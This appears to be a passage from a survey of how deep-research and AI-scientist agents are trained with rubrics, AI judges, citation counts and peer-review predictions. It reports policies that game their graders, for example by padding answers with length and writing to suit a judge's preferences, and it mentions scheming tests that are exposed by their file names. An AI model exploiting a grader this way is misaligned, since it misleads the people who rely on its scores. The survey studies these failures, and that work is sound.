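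A language model sorted the 53,447 rejected credits by the kind of mistake the judge had made. The examples in the table show how a judge could make the same mistakes when scoring research plans.

| Mistake | Share | What it would look like in a research plan |
|---|---|---|
| The judge credits a compound criterion when the answer meets only part of it | 36.0% | The criterion asks for a control group and a reason for choosing it, and the plan has only the control group |
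| The judge infers something that the answer doesn't state | 34.6% | The criterion asks how the test will avoid alerting the model, and the plan just calls the test realistic |
| The judge accepts a related idea or topic in place of the required one | 29.4% | The criterion asks for a measure of lying, and the plan counts all false answers, including honest mistakes |

The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind of mistake were nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. A better judge therefore makes fewer errors that a policy can exploit, but the errors are of the same kinds.

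Mahmoud and colleagues tested a possible training judge, Qwen3-30B-A3B, from the same model family as Goel and colleagues' judge. It agreed with the panel on only 62% of medical criteria and 68% of science ones, and nearly all its errors gave undeserved credit. Goel and colleagues had noticed this leniency in small models and told their judge to list a plan's weaknesses before grading it, which made it stricter. They don't report how much leniency remained.

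Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to decide when to stop training without a stronger judge. They show the policy the rubric, have it write answers, and measure how likely the same policy would be to write those answers without the rubric. As training succeeds, the policy learns to write such answers unaided, so their probabilities with and without the rubric move closer together. In all four main runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score, and the correlation between the two was at least 0.91. It could have helped Goel and colleagues decide when to stop, but it measures only how well the policy has learned the rubric, so it can't detect what the rubric leaves out.

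### An accurate judge with an incomplete list

Mahmoud and colleagues tested whether the rubric was missing criteria by having the panel of three models compare the trained and untrained models' answers twice, once with the rubric and once without it. Their most detailed results are for the medical model trained with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't. Training made the answers nearly three times as long. On a scale from 1 to 7, their completeness rose by 1.07 points, but conciseness fell by 2.91, relevance by 1.10 and factual correctness by 0.85.

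The content of the rubrics probably explains this. About 90% of their weight went to things an answer should contain, such as a named fact, a list of symptoms or advice to see a doctor. Less than 9% went to things it should avoid, such as false claims. It is fairly easy to list the facts an answer should contain, but an answer can be misleading or padded in too many ways to list. During training, the share of satisfied criteria rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for content that should be present, but fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%, for faults that should be absent. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that this is a correlation, and they trained each configuration only once.

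The comparison without a rubric was also biased. Its judges were instructed to pay special attention to false claims and to score a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. That description fits the untrained model's answers rather well. No person compared the answers, so it's hard to know how much human experts would have agreed with the judges.

A stronger judge also reduced the drop in overall quality, from 2.26 points to 0.95 on medical questions and from 1.65 to 0.31 on science, though the untrained model still won most comparisons. Nobody trained a model on a better rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest changing the weights, adding criteria for specific faults, or updating the rubric during training. Results on HealthBench hint indirectly that the first two might work. HealthBench gives 22.5% of its weight to things to avoid, and on its questions the verdicts with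 and without a rubric agreed 58.5% of the time, compared with 27.8% on the original set. The questions also differed, so the rubrics may not be the cause. In Ye and Benton's experiment, repeatedly rewriting the judge's rubric did not help on alignment plans.

Goel and colleagues' result looks better, since human experts preferred the trained model overall. The team limited plan length, stopped training early and graded every criterion against general guidelines, and any of these may explain the difference. But the pattern of gains and losses is similar. Their trained model did best on covering the requirements and worst on feasibility and clarity, and a list of required contents does little to keep plans feasible or clear.

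### How often judges agree with researchers

The case for AI judges also depends on how well they agree with researchers, and agreement is best on narrow questions. For *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark of AI peer reviewers, 15 senior researchers re-scored material on 25 papers using the same criteria as the benchmark's judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.69 for identifying which aspect of a paper a comment addressed, but only 0.33 for both novelty and the severity of a flaw. *PRISM* treats the remaining disagreements as minor because the severity scores never differed by more than one point. However, if most flaws receive similar scores, a judge can stay within a point of the experts and still fail to separate serious flaws from small ones.

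Goel and colleagues compared three judges with the majority of their experts on which of two plans was better.

| Judge | Agreement with experts | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75% | 0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74% | 0.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50% | 0.08 |
| Majority of the three | 69% | 0.30 |

The experts mostly preferred the trained model, so any judge with the same leaning would often agree with them. Kappa corrects for this. Claude Sonnet 4, which did little better than chance, also determined when to stop training. It used the rubric to do so, but it agreed poorly with the experts on individual criteria too, with a kappa of about 0.14. The experts' preference for the step-100 model is therefore better evidence than Claude's scores that the stopping point was reasonable.

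Judges also differ in how strict they are. All the judges in *Idea2Plan* were too lenient, but those in Goel and colleagues' study accepted only 22% to 49% of the criteria that experts had marked as satisfied. The experts gave credit if a plan addressed a criterion at all, while the judges also checked the plan against the guidelines. A judge that is equally strict with every plan does no harm in training, as with Ye and Benton's proxy. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) makes the broader point that an overall agreement rate can hide differences in severity and in what a judge pays attention to.

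Several studies find that an AI judge agrees with an expert about as well as another expert does. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), people with graduate degrees compared reports by automated research systems. The AI judge matched an individual's verdict 68% of the time, while two people matched each other 58% of the time. However, the study used only ten pairs of reports, and the confidence interval for the judge was 54% to 80%. In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026), GPT-5.1 agreed with annotators on which of two proposals was more original in 43 of 60 cases.

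*IdeaScientist* reports that its three best judges correlated at 0.51 to 0.59 with the average of two experts, and describes this as comparable to the 0.56 between the two experts. The comparison slightly favours the judges, because the average of two experts' scores is less noisy than one expert's scores. A third expert of the same quality should correlate with that average at 0.56/√0.78, or about 0.63. The judges were probably a little worse than one expert, although 50 proposals are too few to be sure.

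An AI judge's mistakes may be more dangerous in training than an expert's, even if the two are equally accurate on average. *LitReview Arena* (2026) compared experts and AI judges on literature reviews. Experts agreed 86% of the time on overall usefulness, so review quality is not just a matter of taste. Two AI judges from different companies also agreed more than 70% of the time on every dimension, even those where they matched the experts poorly. *LitReview Arena* concludes that the judges share a preference for fluent, well-formatted text and give too little weight to whether the cited literature supports the claims. Adding more such judges to a panel would not correct this error.

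Some judges also favour work from their own model family. *IdeaScientist* chose Qwen3.6-27B as its main judge partly because this bias was negligible, and lower than in the more capable Claude 4.8. The same bias may have affected Goel and colleagues' scores. With GPT-5 as judge, GPT-5's plans for machine-learning goals satisfied 15 percentage points more of the criteria than the next-best model's plans. The lead was only about six points with Claude as judge and seven with Gemini. But GPT-5 also agreed best with the human experts, so better judgement may explain part of the difference.

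The evidence for length is stronger, since answers grew longer during training in all three experiments when their length wasn't limited. The rubrics are part of the cause, because a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. None of these studies isolates the effect of a confident tone.

### Merits that nobody listed

A rubric gives no reward for a strength that its writer didn't anticipate. Goel and colleagues' criteria came from one paper's way of solving a problem. The rubric for the documentation goal requires a trial-and-error method that imitates how people learn to use tools, so a plan that used a different, better method would lose that point. A plan arguing that the goal rested on a mistake would score badly. Two plans that each satisfy eight criteria get the same reward, even if one contains a far more important idea.

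Rubrics can also miss faults that their writers did not anticipate, and these may matter more in alignment research. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of a test for scheming stored in a file whose name reveals that it is a test. A rubric would penalise this only if its writer already knew that models can read file names and act on them. Rubrics drawn from published papers cover the mistakes that researchers have learned to look for, but alignment researchers have so far had few chances to learn from failures of highly capable systems.

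Goel and colleagues' general guidelines include a rule that a plan should have no overlooked flaws, which could in principle cover anything. But judges apply this rule less consistently. On machine-learning goals, agreement between pairs of judges (kappa) was 0.57 to 0.59 on whether a plan handled everything in a criterion, and 0.25 to 0.28 on whether it had overlooked a flaw. The more open-ended a criterion is, the more it resembles the vague overall verdict that the rubric was meant to replace.

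## How deep-research and AI-scientist agents have been trained, 2024 to 2026

Developers have also used rubrics and AI judges to train agents for much longer jobs than writing a single plan. A deep-research agent searches the web and the scientific literature to answer a question, weighs what it finds, and writes a report with citations. An AI-scientist system takes a topic, proposes a new idea, runs experiments and writes a paper about them. Reinforcement learning is now a common way to build deep-research agents, but most AI-scientist systems are existing models run in a loop.

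### Questions with one known answer

The simplest way to reward a deep-research agent is to ask it questions with known short answers. For example, to answer where the architect of a certain bridge was born, the agent has to find the architect and then the birthplace, and a program can compare its answer with the stored one. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites Search-R1 and WebExplorer as open agents trained with GRPO on such questions.

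This reward depends only on the final answer. A question like "What evidence is there that language models behave differently when they are being tested?" has no stored answer to compare with. A good report would select the important experiments, explain why some conflict, and give a source for each claim, but training on short questions does not reward any of this.

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai et al., 2026) measured the effect of short-answer training on four benchmarks of long reports. Search-R1, a 7-billion-parameter model, averaged 14.9 points, and another agent trained on short answers averaged 10.3. Qwen3-8B, with search tools but no special training, averaged 31.9. Short-answer training doesn't always lead to such low scores, since Tongyi DeepResearch, a larger agent trained mainly on short tasks, reached 50.0. The size of the gap also depends on how the test is run. On ResearchQA, one of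 the four benchmarks, Search-R1 scored 27.9 in *DR Tulu* but 63.1 in *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (Mei, Gu et al., 2026), which used a simulated search engine.

Skill seems to carry over more easily from long reports to short answers than the other way around. Shao and colleagues used only long-report questions for reinforcement learning, and their agent's accuracy on three short-answer tests rose from 58.0% to 61.3%.

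### DR Tulu and criteria that change during training

DR Tulu, released in November 2025, was the first open model trained with reinforcement learning directly on long reports. Its developers started from Qwen3-8B and trained it in two stages. They first taught it to search, reason and cite by having it imitate about 16,000 examples of research by GPT-5. They then used reinforcement learning on about 9,000 open-ended questions, with rewards from a rubric that changed during training.

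1. Before training, a program searches the web for each question, and GPT-4.1 turns the results into an initial list of criteria. These stay in use throughout.
2. At each step, the policy researches the question several times and writes several reports.
3. GPT-4.1 reads the reports, the search results behind them and the current criteria. It then adds criteria for strengths that the list doesn't cover and for faults that it sees in the reports.
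4. GPT-4.1-mini scores each report on each criterion as 0, 0.5 or 1. The weighted total is the main reward, and there are additional rewards for format, searching and citations.
5. The program deletes any added criterion on which all the reports scored the same, and keeps a limited number of those whose scores vary most.

Changing the criteria lets the grader respond to faults that nobody predicted. In a small trial with one question, which asked for a survey paper, some reports contained irrelevant Python code, which became rarer after a new criterion penalised it. The criteria can also catch reports that copy sources word for word, which makes their citations look accurate.

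However, GRPO learns only from differences within a group, so a criterion has no effect if every report meets it or every report fails it. Training therefore can't correct a mistaken assumption that all the reports share, which is the kind of error that worries Bowkis and colleagues.

The results after each stage were as follows, with OpenAI's commercial agent for comparison.

| | Scientific literature | Health | ResearchQA | DeepResearch Bench | Average |
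|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with search tools | 57.2 | 5.9 | 46.3 | 18.2 | 31.9 |
| After imitation | 72.3 | 38.1 | 68.5 | 39.0 | 54.5 |
| After reinforcement learning | 88.3 | 52.8 | 75.7 | 45.4 | 65.6 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 79.6 | 53.8 | 79.2 | 46.9 | 64.9 |

The paper gives 53.9 for the second average, but the four scores average 54.5. Imitating GPT-5 therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the total gain. DR Tulu's small lead over OpenAI Deep Research comes from the scientific-literature benchmark, which also scores citations. OpenAI's agent is slightly ahead on the other three. DR Tulu costs about $0.002 per question to run, compared with $1.80 for OpenAI's agent. Training it took 27,000 processor-hours, or about ten weeks on 16 processors.

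Changing the criteria during training contributed only a small part of the improvement. When Shao and colleagues kept the initial criteria fixed, average performance was at most two points lower, though the gap widened as training continued. Searching before writing the criteria also helped. Over 500 training steps, the model's average score rose from 54.7 to 55.6 with criteria that GPT-4.1 wrote from memory, and to 56.7 with criteria based on a search. Nearly all of the second gain came from the scientific-literature benchmark, and the score on ResearchQA fell. The questions in this test came from a single scientific source, which may be why.

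Shao and colleagues also replaced both GPT models with Qwen3-8B, the model they had started from. After 1,000 steps, the average was 58.3, compared with 59.6 with the GPT models. This suggests that a developer without a stronger model to use as a judge could still train this way, although the imitation stage had already used GPT-5.

### Criteria from people, from prior research and from stages of work

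Three methods from 2026 get their criteria in other ways. Lv and colleagues, at Tencent and two Chinese universities, learned theirs from expert preferences. Sixteen experts, each with at least a master's degree, compared pairs of reports on 5,651 questions, and at least three of them judged each pair. The researchers had already discarded weak reports, so the comparisons were fairly hard. They trained a model to write a rubric for each question. The model's main reward was +1 if a judge using its rubric scored the experts' preferred report higher and −1 if not.

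On questions it hadn't seen, the best rubric writer picked the preferred report 65.7% of the time. Rubrics that GPT-5 wrote without this training were right 60.8% of the time, and a general rubric written by people was right 48.8% of the time, no better than guessing.

The rubric writer is probably much further from the practical upper limit than Lv and colleagues suggest. They set that limit at 71.4%, the rate at which pairs of experts agree, but the correct answer in their test is a majority vote of at least three experts. At that rate of agreement, the majority would be right about 92% of the time if experts err independently.

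The learned rubrics still made better rewards. When Lv and colleagues used them to train Tongyi DeepResearch, its score on DeepResearch Bench rose from 41.8 to 49.3, compared with 42.9 after training with a general rubric and 43.4 with GPT-5's rubrics. A five-point gain in matching human preferences therefore went with a six-point gain after training.

Mei and colleagues treat working out what a good answer must contain as a research task in itself. Their method, DR-Rubric, has an agent search repeatedly for the facts, requirements and common mistakes relevant to a question, then turn its notes into yes-or-no criteria. The reward is the share of criteria that a report meets. They trained Qwen3-8B to imitate 1,000 examples, then used reinforcement learning on 1,000 questions with criteria that GPT-5 produced this way. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 69.9 to 73.7 on ResearchQA and from 39.4 to 43.0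 on DeepResearch Bench. Training with criteria from existing benchmarks, many written by experts, worked almost as well, with scores of 73.2 and 42.6, so GPT-5's criteria could replace them here but were not clearly better.

Mei and colleagues then removed GPT-5 and let the model write its own criteria, train on them, and write new ones. After three rounds on the same 1,000 questions, it scored 72.4 and 39.5 on these two benchmarks and did better than the GPT-5 version on tests of expert knowledge. To see when this would fail, they ran more rounds with a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. After the fourth round, its average on research tasks fell from 51.3 to 22.7, and in the fifth, training broke down completely. In each round, the model that would write the next criteria had been trained on rewards that were already distorted.

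Before the collapse, the proportion of rewards at the extremes (0, or 0.99 and above) rose from 5% in the second round to almost 20% in the third. Mei and colleagues propose stopping when this proportion exceeds both 15% and twice its previous value. They saw the same pattern in a model with 14 billion weights, but two models are not much evidence for an exact threshold.

In Li, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *RubricEM*, the criteria follow the stages of the work. The agent plans, researches, reviews its evidence and writes an answer, and a judge scores each stage against separate criteria. An early stage also gets some credit for the stages after it:

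return for a stage = its own score + weighted sum of the later stages' scores

Suppose the reward for a plan is its own score plus half the total score of the later stages. Agent A scores 0.4 for its plan and 0.6, 0.5 and 0.8 for the later stages, so its plan's reward is 0.4 + 0.5 × 1.9 = 1.35. Agent B scores 0.6 for its plan and 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 for the later stages, so its plan's reward is 0.6 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 1.10. The judge preferred B's plan, but training favours A's because it led to better work. With a single score for the whole report, the agent would get no separate feedback on its plan. Li and colleagues show mathematically that scoring by stage helps when the information it adds outweighs the judge's mistakes about the intermediate steps, so the gain depends on how well a judge can assess a plan.

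The agent writes criteria for itself while planning, but these never count towards its reward, since it could otherwise set itself easy ones. It also learns to write notes on finished attempts, which later attempts can consult. Training started from Qwen3-8B. Imitating Gemini 3.1 Pro raised the average score over four benchmarks from 33.9 to 49.2, and 1,400 steps of reinforcement learning then raised it to 55.5. DR Tulu scored 53.6 on the same four, three of which had also appeared in its own tests.

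All four methods report results on DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 research tasks, half in English and half in Chinese.

| Method | Source of the criteria | Weights in the model | Reinforcement learning | Score before and after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | GPT-4.1 compares the agent's reports | 8 billion | About 9,000 questions | 39.0 → 45.4 |
| Lv and colleagues | A model trained on expert preferences | 30 billion | About 4,500 questions | 41.8 → 49.3 |
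| DR-Rubric | GPT-5 researches the question first | 8 billion | 1,000 questions | 39.4 → 43.0 |
| RubricEM | Gemini 3 Flash compares attempts, stage by stage | 8 billion | 1,400 steps | 43.0 → 47.8 |

Scores are comparable within a row but not across rows, because different rows use different search tools and starting models. When Mei and colleagues tested DR Tulu in their own set-up, it scored 35.5 on DeepResearch Bench, lower than the version without reinforcement learning, which contradicts the result in the first row. Their claim that DR-Rubric does better with a small fraction of the training data is based on results from that set-up.

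Li and colleagues made a better-controlled comparison. They trained four copies of the same model for 600 steps, one of them with DR Tulu's reward. Scoring by stage and learning from notes each gave a higher average score than training with DR Tulu's reward, and combining them gave the highest. Each run took about eight days on 16 processors. They evaluated the copies on only 100 questions per benchmark.

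### What a search can tell the grader

Language models measured these gains by grading reports against lists of criteria, much as in training. An agent could therefore raise its scores partly by learning what such graders reward, as happened in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiments. Shao and colleagues found that the versions of DR Tulu with the highest training reward were not always the best on the benchmarks. They suspect the agent had learned some preferences of the judge used in training.

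The DR Tulu team also had medical experts write 47 questions about disease-causing gene variants. DR Tulu supported its claims with sources about as well as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did, but it included fewer of the facts on the experts' list. An alignment team with the same problem could get a well-sourced survey of the evidence on deception that omits the decisive experiment.

Searching improves the grading of reports because the information a grader needs already exists. When a model wrote grading criteria from memory, 22% of them named something specific that a report should contain, such as a particular benchmark, compared with 56% when it searched first. A grader can look up which experiments a survey should mention. But if an agent claims to have found a new way to detect scheming, a search can't establish that the claim is true. A rubric could require the agent to have run a control,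 but someone would still have to test whether the method works.

### AI scientists built from existing models

The best-known AI-scientist system comes from the Tokyo company Sakana AI. *The AI Scientist* (2024) introduced it with a built-in AI reviewer and left open whether it could ever propose ideas that change a field. *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) added a search over many versions of an experiment. In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) describe both approaches and state that the system uses existing foundation models. The system may train small models as part of an experiment, but its own weights stay the same.

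Selection takes place at several points.

1. The system proposes research directions and discards those too similar to published papers.
2. It writes code for an experiment, runs several versions and passes the best one to the next stage. The stages are a first attempt, tuning, the main experiments, and tests of which parts of the method matter.
3. It writes the paper, and the Automated Reviewer produces five reviews and a final verdict.

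People also chose the most promising outputs at each stage before the team submitted three papers to a conference workshop, where one scored above the average acceptance threshold. The result therefore reflects both the system's work and human selection. Yamada and colleagues point out that the system would have produced the chosen papers without this filtering, though among many others and at greater cost. A fully automated system would still have to identify them itself.

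The Automated Reviewer is a possible substitute for those people. Yamada and colleagues tested it on papers submitted to a machine-learning conference in 2025, after its training data ended. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on accepted and rejected papers, was 66%, the same as a group of human reviewers achieved in an earlier study. But it seldom rejected papers that the conference had accepted, while the human reviewers rejected about half of such papers. It also accepted 52% of the papers that the conference had rejected, compared with 17% for the human reviewers, so it isn't much use for choosing among an AI scientist's outputs.

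Yamada and colleagues also report that papers improve with newer models and more computing time, but they measured both trends with the Automated Reviewer's scores. They list undeveloped ideas, wrong implementations and invented citations among the common failures. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) cites an independent evaluation of the original system that found weak literature reviews and frequent experiment failures.

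Google's Co-Scientist stops earlier, at a hypothesis and a plan for testing it. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes Gemini agents that propose hypotheses, others that criticise them, and a ranking agent that compares them in a tournament. Each hypothesis has an Elo rating, as in chess, which rises when it wins a comparison. Another agent rewrites promising hypotheses, and the patterns of wins and losses guide the next round.

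The self-improvement that Gottweis and colleagues describe is an improvement in the set of hypotheses. They describe the design as independent of the underlying model, and the gains come from spending more computing time on a problem. Ratings rose steadily across 203 research goals, but the system's own judge assigned them, so the rise could reflect better hypotheses or hypotheses that suit the judge.

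The tests outside the tournament are stronger evidence. In blind comparisons on 11 biomedical problems, experts preferred Co-Scientist's hypotheses. Laboratory tests confirmed some of its suggestions for using existing drugs against leukaemia. Its explanation of how certain genetic elements spread between bacterial species matched a result that researchers had found but not yet published. These successes show that the system can contribute to original research when scientists choose the questions, help select what to test, and check the ideas in the laboratory.

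Later systems vary the arrangement of agents. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, a person talks only to a managing agent, while a research agent works with a critic and a reviewer. The feedback is text, as in Co-Scientist. *ResearchStudio-Idea* (2026) cites an analysis of four attempts to produce a machine-learning paper autonomously. The recurring failures included declaring success too early and weak taste in experiments. Running more rounds with the same model may not fix these failures, which is one reason to train the model instead.

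### Training on the measured results of ideas

A low reward for a finished paper could be due to a bad idea or bad code, so *IdeaScientist* trains agents only to produce the proposal. It trains them separately to find the limitations of closely related work, look for solutions in other fields, and develop these into a plan.

Lu, Konan and Liu (2026), in *Scientist World*, take a different route and reward ideas by their experimental results. AI agents turned 1,000 machine-learning papers into small research tasks by reproducing each paper's method and fixing the data, the metrics and the rules. A new method earns points for improving on the reproduced one:

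score = 100 × sum over metrics of [weight × gain / (spread × b)]

The spread is how much leading AI models' results vary on that metric, and b is a constant chosen so that those models' scores have an average absolute value of 100. For example, with one metric, a spread of 4 points and b = 0.5, a gain of 2 points scores 100. A score of 0 means the result equals that of the paper's method.

Qwen3-8B was trained to propose ideas, first by imitating 1,000 examples from recorded research attempts, then by reinforcement learning (GRPO) on 1,500 ideas that already had measured scores. Because the model was too small to run long experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol implemented every idea under the same conditions. On ten tasks from papers held out of training, the median score was 41 for the untrained model's ideas, 84 after imitation and 106 after reinforcement learning.

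This is direct evidence that training on measured results can teach a model to propose better ideas. But the test had only ten tasks, so one or two unusual results could shift the median considerably, and two-thirds of the gain came from imitation. Even the untrained model's ideas usually beat the published method, so GPT-5.6 Sol and the ease of improving on a scaled-down experiment probably explain much of the success.

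The model's ideas were new in that nobody had tested them on the task, so its work went beyond summarising sources. But, as with the Kaggle tasks, the model didn't choose the question or the measure of progress.

Lu and colleagues hold back half of each task's evaluation to catch ideas that merely exploit the visible tests. Their reinforcement learning used ideas already scored in earlier runs, so the model was never rewarded for its own new ideas. It is still unknown whether the model would learn to exploit the tasks if it were rewarded for new ideas.

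## Citations, peer-review acceptance and adoption as rewards

Lu and colleagues had to turn 1,000 papers into small experiments before they could score a new idea. The research community already judges papers, at no cost to a developer, when reviewers accept or reject them, later authors cite them, and other teams adopt their methods.

Citations, peer-review decisions and adoption provide far more judgments of research than anyone could commission. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) used citation counts for 2.1 million papers published through 2024. These judgments also come from many people, so one person's quirks matter less than in an expert rating. A researcher who builds on a method usually has to get it working first, so citations partly reflect whether the work was useful. The judgments also cover research that has no benchmark, such as interpretability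 findings, which is one reason Konan, Liu and Liu (2026) set out to predict peer review in *PaperScorer*.

Developers can't realistically train directly on the research community's verdicts, which are too few and arrive too slowly. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the machine-learning conference NeurIPS received 9,122 submissions in 2021 and took four months to decide on them. Ye and Benton's direct training needed about 100,000 scored outputs, about as many as the submissions to eleven such conferences. Developers therefore train a model to predict the community's verdict and use its predictions as the reward.

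### From citation counts to a reward

Tong and colleagues carried this out in full, from raw citation counts to a trained generator of research ideas.

1. They paired papers from the same subfield and a similar date. They kept a pair if one paper had at least 8 more citations than the other and the gap was at least 30% of the larger count. Papers with 20 and 10 citations form a pair, but papers with 100 and 80 don't. This gave 720,341 pairs.
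2. A language model, the judge, reads the two titles, abstracts and dates, writes out its reasoning, and names the paper that it expects to have more citations. Training gives it 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. A separate model, the generator, reads the title and abstract of a highly cited recent paper and writes eight proposals for follow-up work, each as a title and abstract.
4. The judge compares every proposal with the other seven, which takes 28 comparisons. A proposal's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins, so one that beats five of the other seven earns 5/7, or 0.71.
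5. Reinforcement learning with GRPO makes the winning proposals more likely.

The table shows the accuracy of the larger judge, Qwen3-30B. A prediction counted as correct only if the judge picked the right paper in both orders of presentation.

| Test | Pairs | Untrained | Trained on citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers from the training period | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers published in 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
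| Reviewers' ratings at the conference ICLR | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Attention in news and social media | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |
| Citations, biology preprints | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |

GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% on the first test without training on citations. The judge's accuracy held up on papers from 2025, which were published after its training data ended. Its accuracy also improved when both papers in a pair had the same author, which makes it less likely that the judge had learned only to recognise famous laboratories.

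The test pairs were easier than the training pairs, though. On the first test, the papers differed by at least 32 citations and by at least half of the larger count. The ICLR pairs came from the best-rated and worst-rated tenths of submissions, typically six points apart on a ten-point scale. The results show that the judge can separate very successful papers from unsuccessful ones, but they are weaker evidence that it can rank two decent ones. The training data is also skewed toward physics, which accounts for 83% of the pairs.

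*ForeCite* (2025) predicts a paper's citation rate instead of comparing two papers. Its predictions correlated at 0.826 with the true ranking, but they got worse just one month outside the training period. Tong and colleagues' judge probably suffers less from this drift because it compares papers of the same age, so a general rise or fall in citations affects both alike. *ForeCite* also relied mostly on the title and abstract.

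### Ideas that nobody carried out

Tong and colleagues tested the generator by having GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro vote on which of two ideas would attract more citations. The trained 30-billion-parameter generator beat its untrained version in 81.5% of comparisons on papers from the training period and 83.0% on later papers. A 50% win rate would mean no improvement.

However, when the reward came from a small judge that had never been trained on citations, the generator still won 73.0% and 70.5% of the time, so roughly two-thirds of the improvement didn't depend on the citation data. Training against almost any language model may teach a generator to write abstracts that language models rate highly.

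Tong and colleagues point out that nobody tested any of the ideas experimentally. They checked the three-model vote against real papers, where it picked the more cited one 84.4% of the time. But a real abstract describes finished work, while the generator can produce whatever sounds most impressive, and neither the reward nor the test would change if the idea were wrong.

### Two committees, one paper

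Acceptance has a different weakness, which is that reviewing committees can disagree about the same paper. NeurIPS measured this in 2014 and 2021 by sending about 10% of submissions to two independent committees, which in 2021 didn't know about the experiment. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) revisits the 2014 experiment, which Cortes and Lawrence ran as chairs.

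| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees reviewed | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement if both had decided at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

The 2021 figure slightly overstates how often the committees agreed, because it counts as agreement 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the reviews. Without them, the committees disagreed on 203 of 764 papers, or 27%. Some authors also put more effort into answering whichever set of reviewers seemed friendlier, which may have distorted the results. *The Review Lottery* (2026) estimated the same quantity from ICLR reviews between 2017 and 2025, and its simulation with three reviewers per committee matched the 2021 result.

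The two 2021 committees agreed least on which papers were outstanding. They chose 29 and 25 papers for special presentations, and only three were on both lists. An agent rewarded for outstanding rather than acceptable work would get a nearly random reward.

When Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the officials responsible about the disagreements between committees, 48% of the answers described a borderline paper. In other cases, one committee had found an incorrect proof, a flawed method or close earlier work that the other had missed. Randomness about borderline papers does little harm to a predictor that learns from thousands of decisions, but flaws that most reviewers overlook would still mislead it. Cortes and Lawrence similarly note that committees would agree perfectly and still be wrong if they accepted papers by counting their references.

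Cortes and Lawrence also compared reviewers' scores with the papers' citations seven years later. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. They concluded that the reviewers were better at recognising weak papers than at choosing among good ones. This seems reasonable, although the narrow range of scores among accepted papers would weaken any correlation.

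Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews was the best predictor of citations, with a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that this confidence reflects how clearly a paper is written. If so, a citation reward partly trains a system to write clearly, which is useful but doesn't make its findings correct.

These findings are consistent with the 88.5% that Tong and colleagues' judge achieved on ICLR ratings. Reviews and citations agree when one paper is very good and the other very bad, but they diverge for less extreme pairs.

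### Predicting acceptance from the paper alone

Konan and colleagues used the 2021 disagreement rate to estimate how well anyone could predict acceptance. They assumed that each paper has its own probability p of being accepted by a randomly chosen committee, so two committees disagree about it with probability 2p(1 − p). Someone who knew that a paper had p = 0.6 would predict acceptance and still be wrong 40% of the time. They fitted a distribution of p to an acceptance rate of 26% and a disagreement rate of 23%, and estimated that a forecaster who knew every paper's p would be right about 80% of the time on a set with equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers. They treat this as a rough guide because it depends on a single experiment.

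One study trained Qwen2.5 models with seven billion parameters on anonymised papers and their final decisions. The best version, which took images of the pages as input, correctly predicted the decision for 68.3% of recent ICLR papers and 77.5% of recent papers in a wider collection of machine-learning preprints. The best general-purpose models reached 65.6% and 68.5%. The preprint labels are less reliable because a paper counted as rejected if it used a conference's format but didn't appear in the proceedings, and some of these papers may never have been submitted.

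Some of the signal has little to do with the science. A simple formula based on features such as length and the number of references to figures was right 61.1% of the time on ICLR papers, and length had the largest weight. When Konan and colleagues shrank a whole paper into one image, in which a model could read only about 30% of the text, accuracy fell by just 2.2 points. They suspect that a paper's look carries some of the signal. Relying on such features is harmless in a forecast, but an agent trained on this score could raise it by writing longer papers with more polished figures.

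Every model tested had near-chance accuracy on papers with middling ratings. A reward from these predictors would be useful to an agent while its papers were poor, but much less so once they became average. Accuracy also fell sharply between the 2025 and 2026 conferences, so Konan and colleagues expect that such predictors will need regular retraining.

They also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model reasoned about each paper before deciding and was rewarded mainly for the right decision. It reached only 55% to 56% on ICLR papers, probably because a single noisy yes or no is too little feedback for a long chain of reasoning. A research agent rewarded with real decisions would have a worse version of the same problem. Suppose it can write two kinds of paper, one that reviewers accept 30% of the time and another that they accept 20% of the time. If it submits one of each, the probability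 that only the better kind is accepted is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, and the probability that only the worse kind is accepted is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. In the other 62% of cases, both papers get the same reward and the agent learns nothing about which kind is better.

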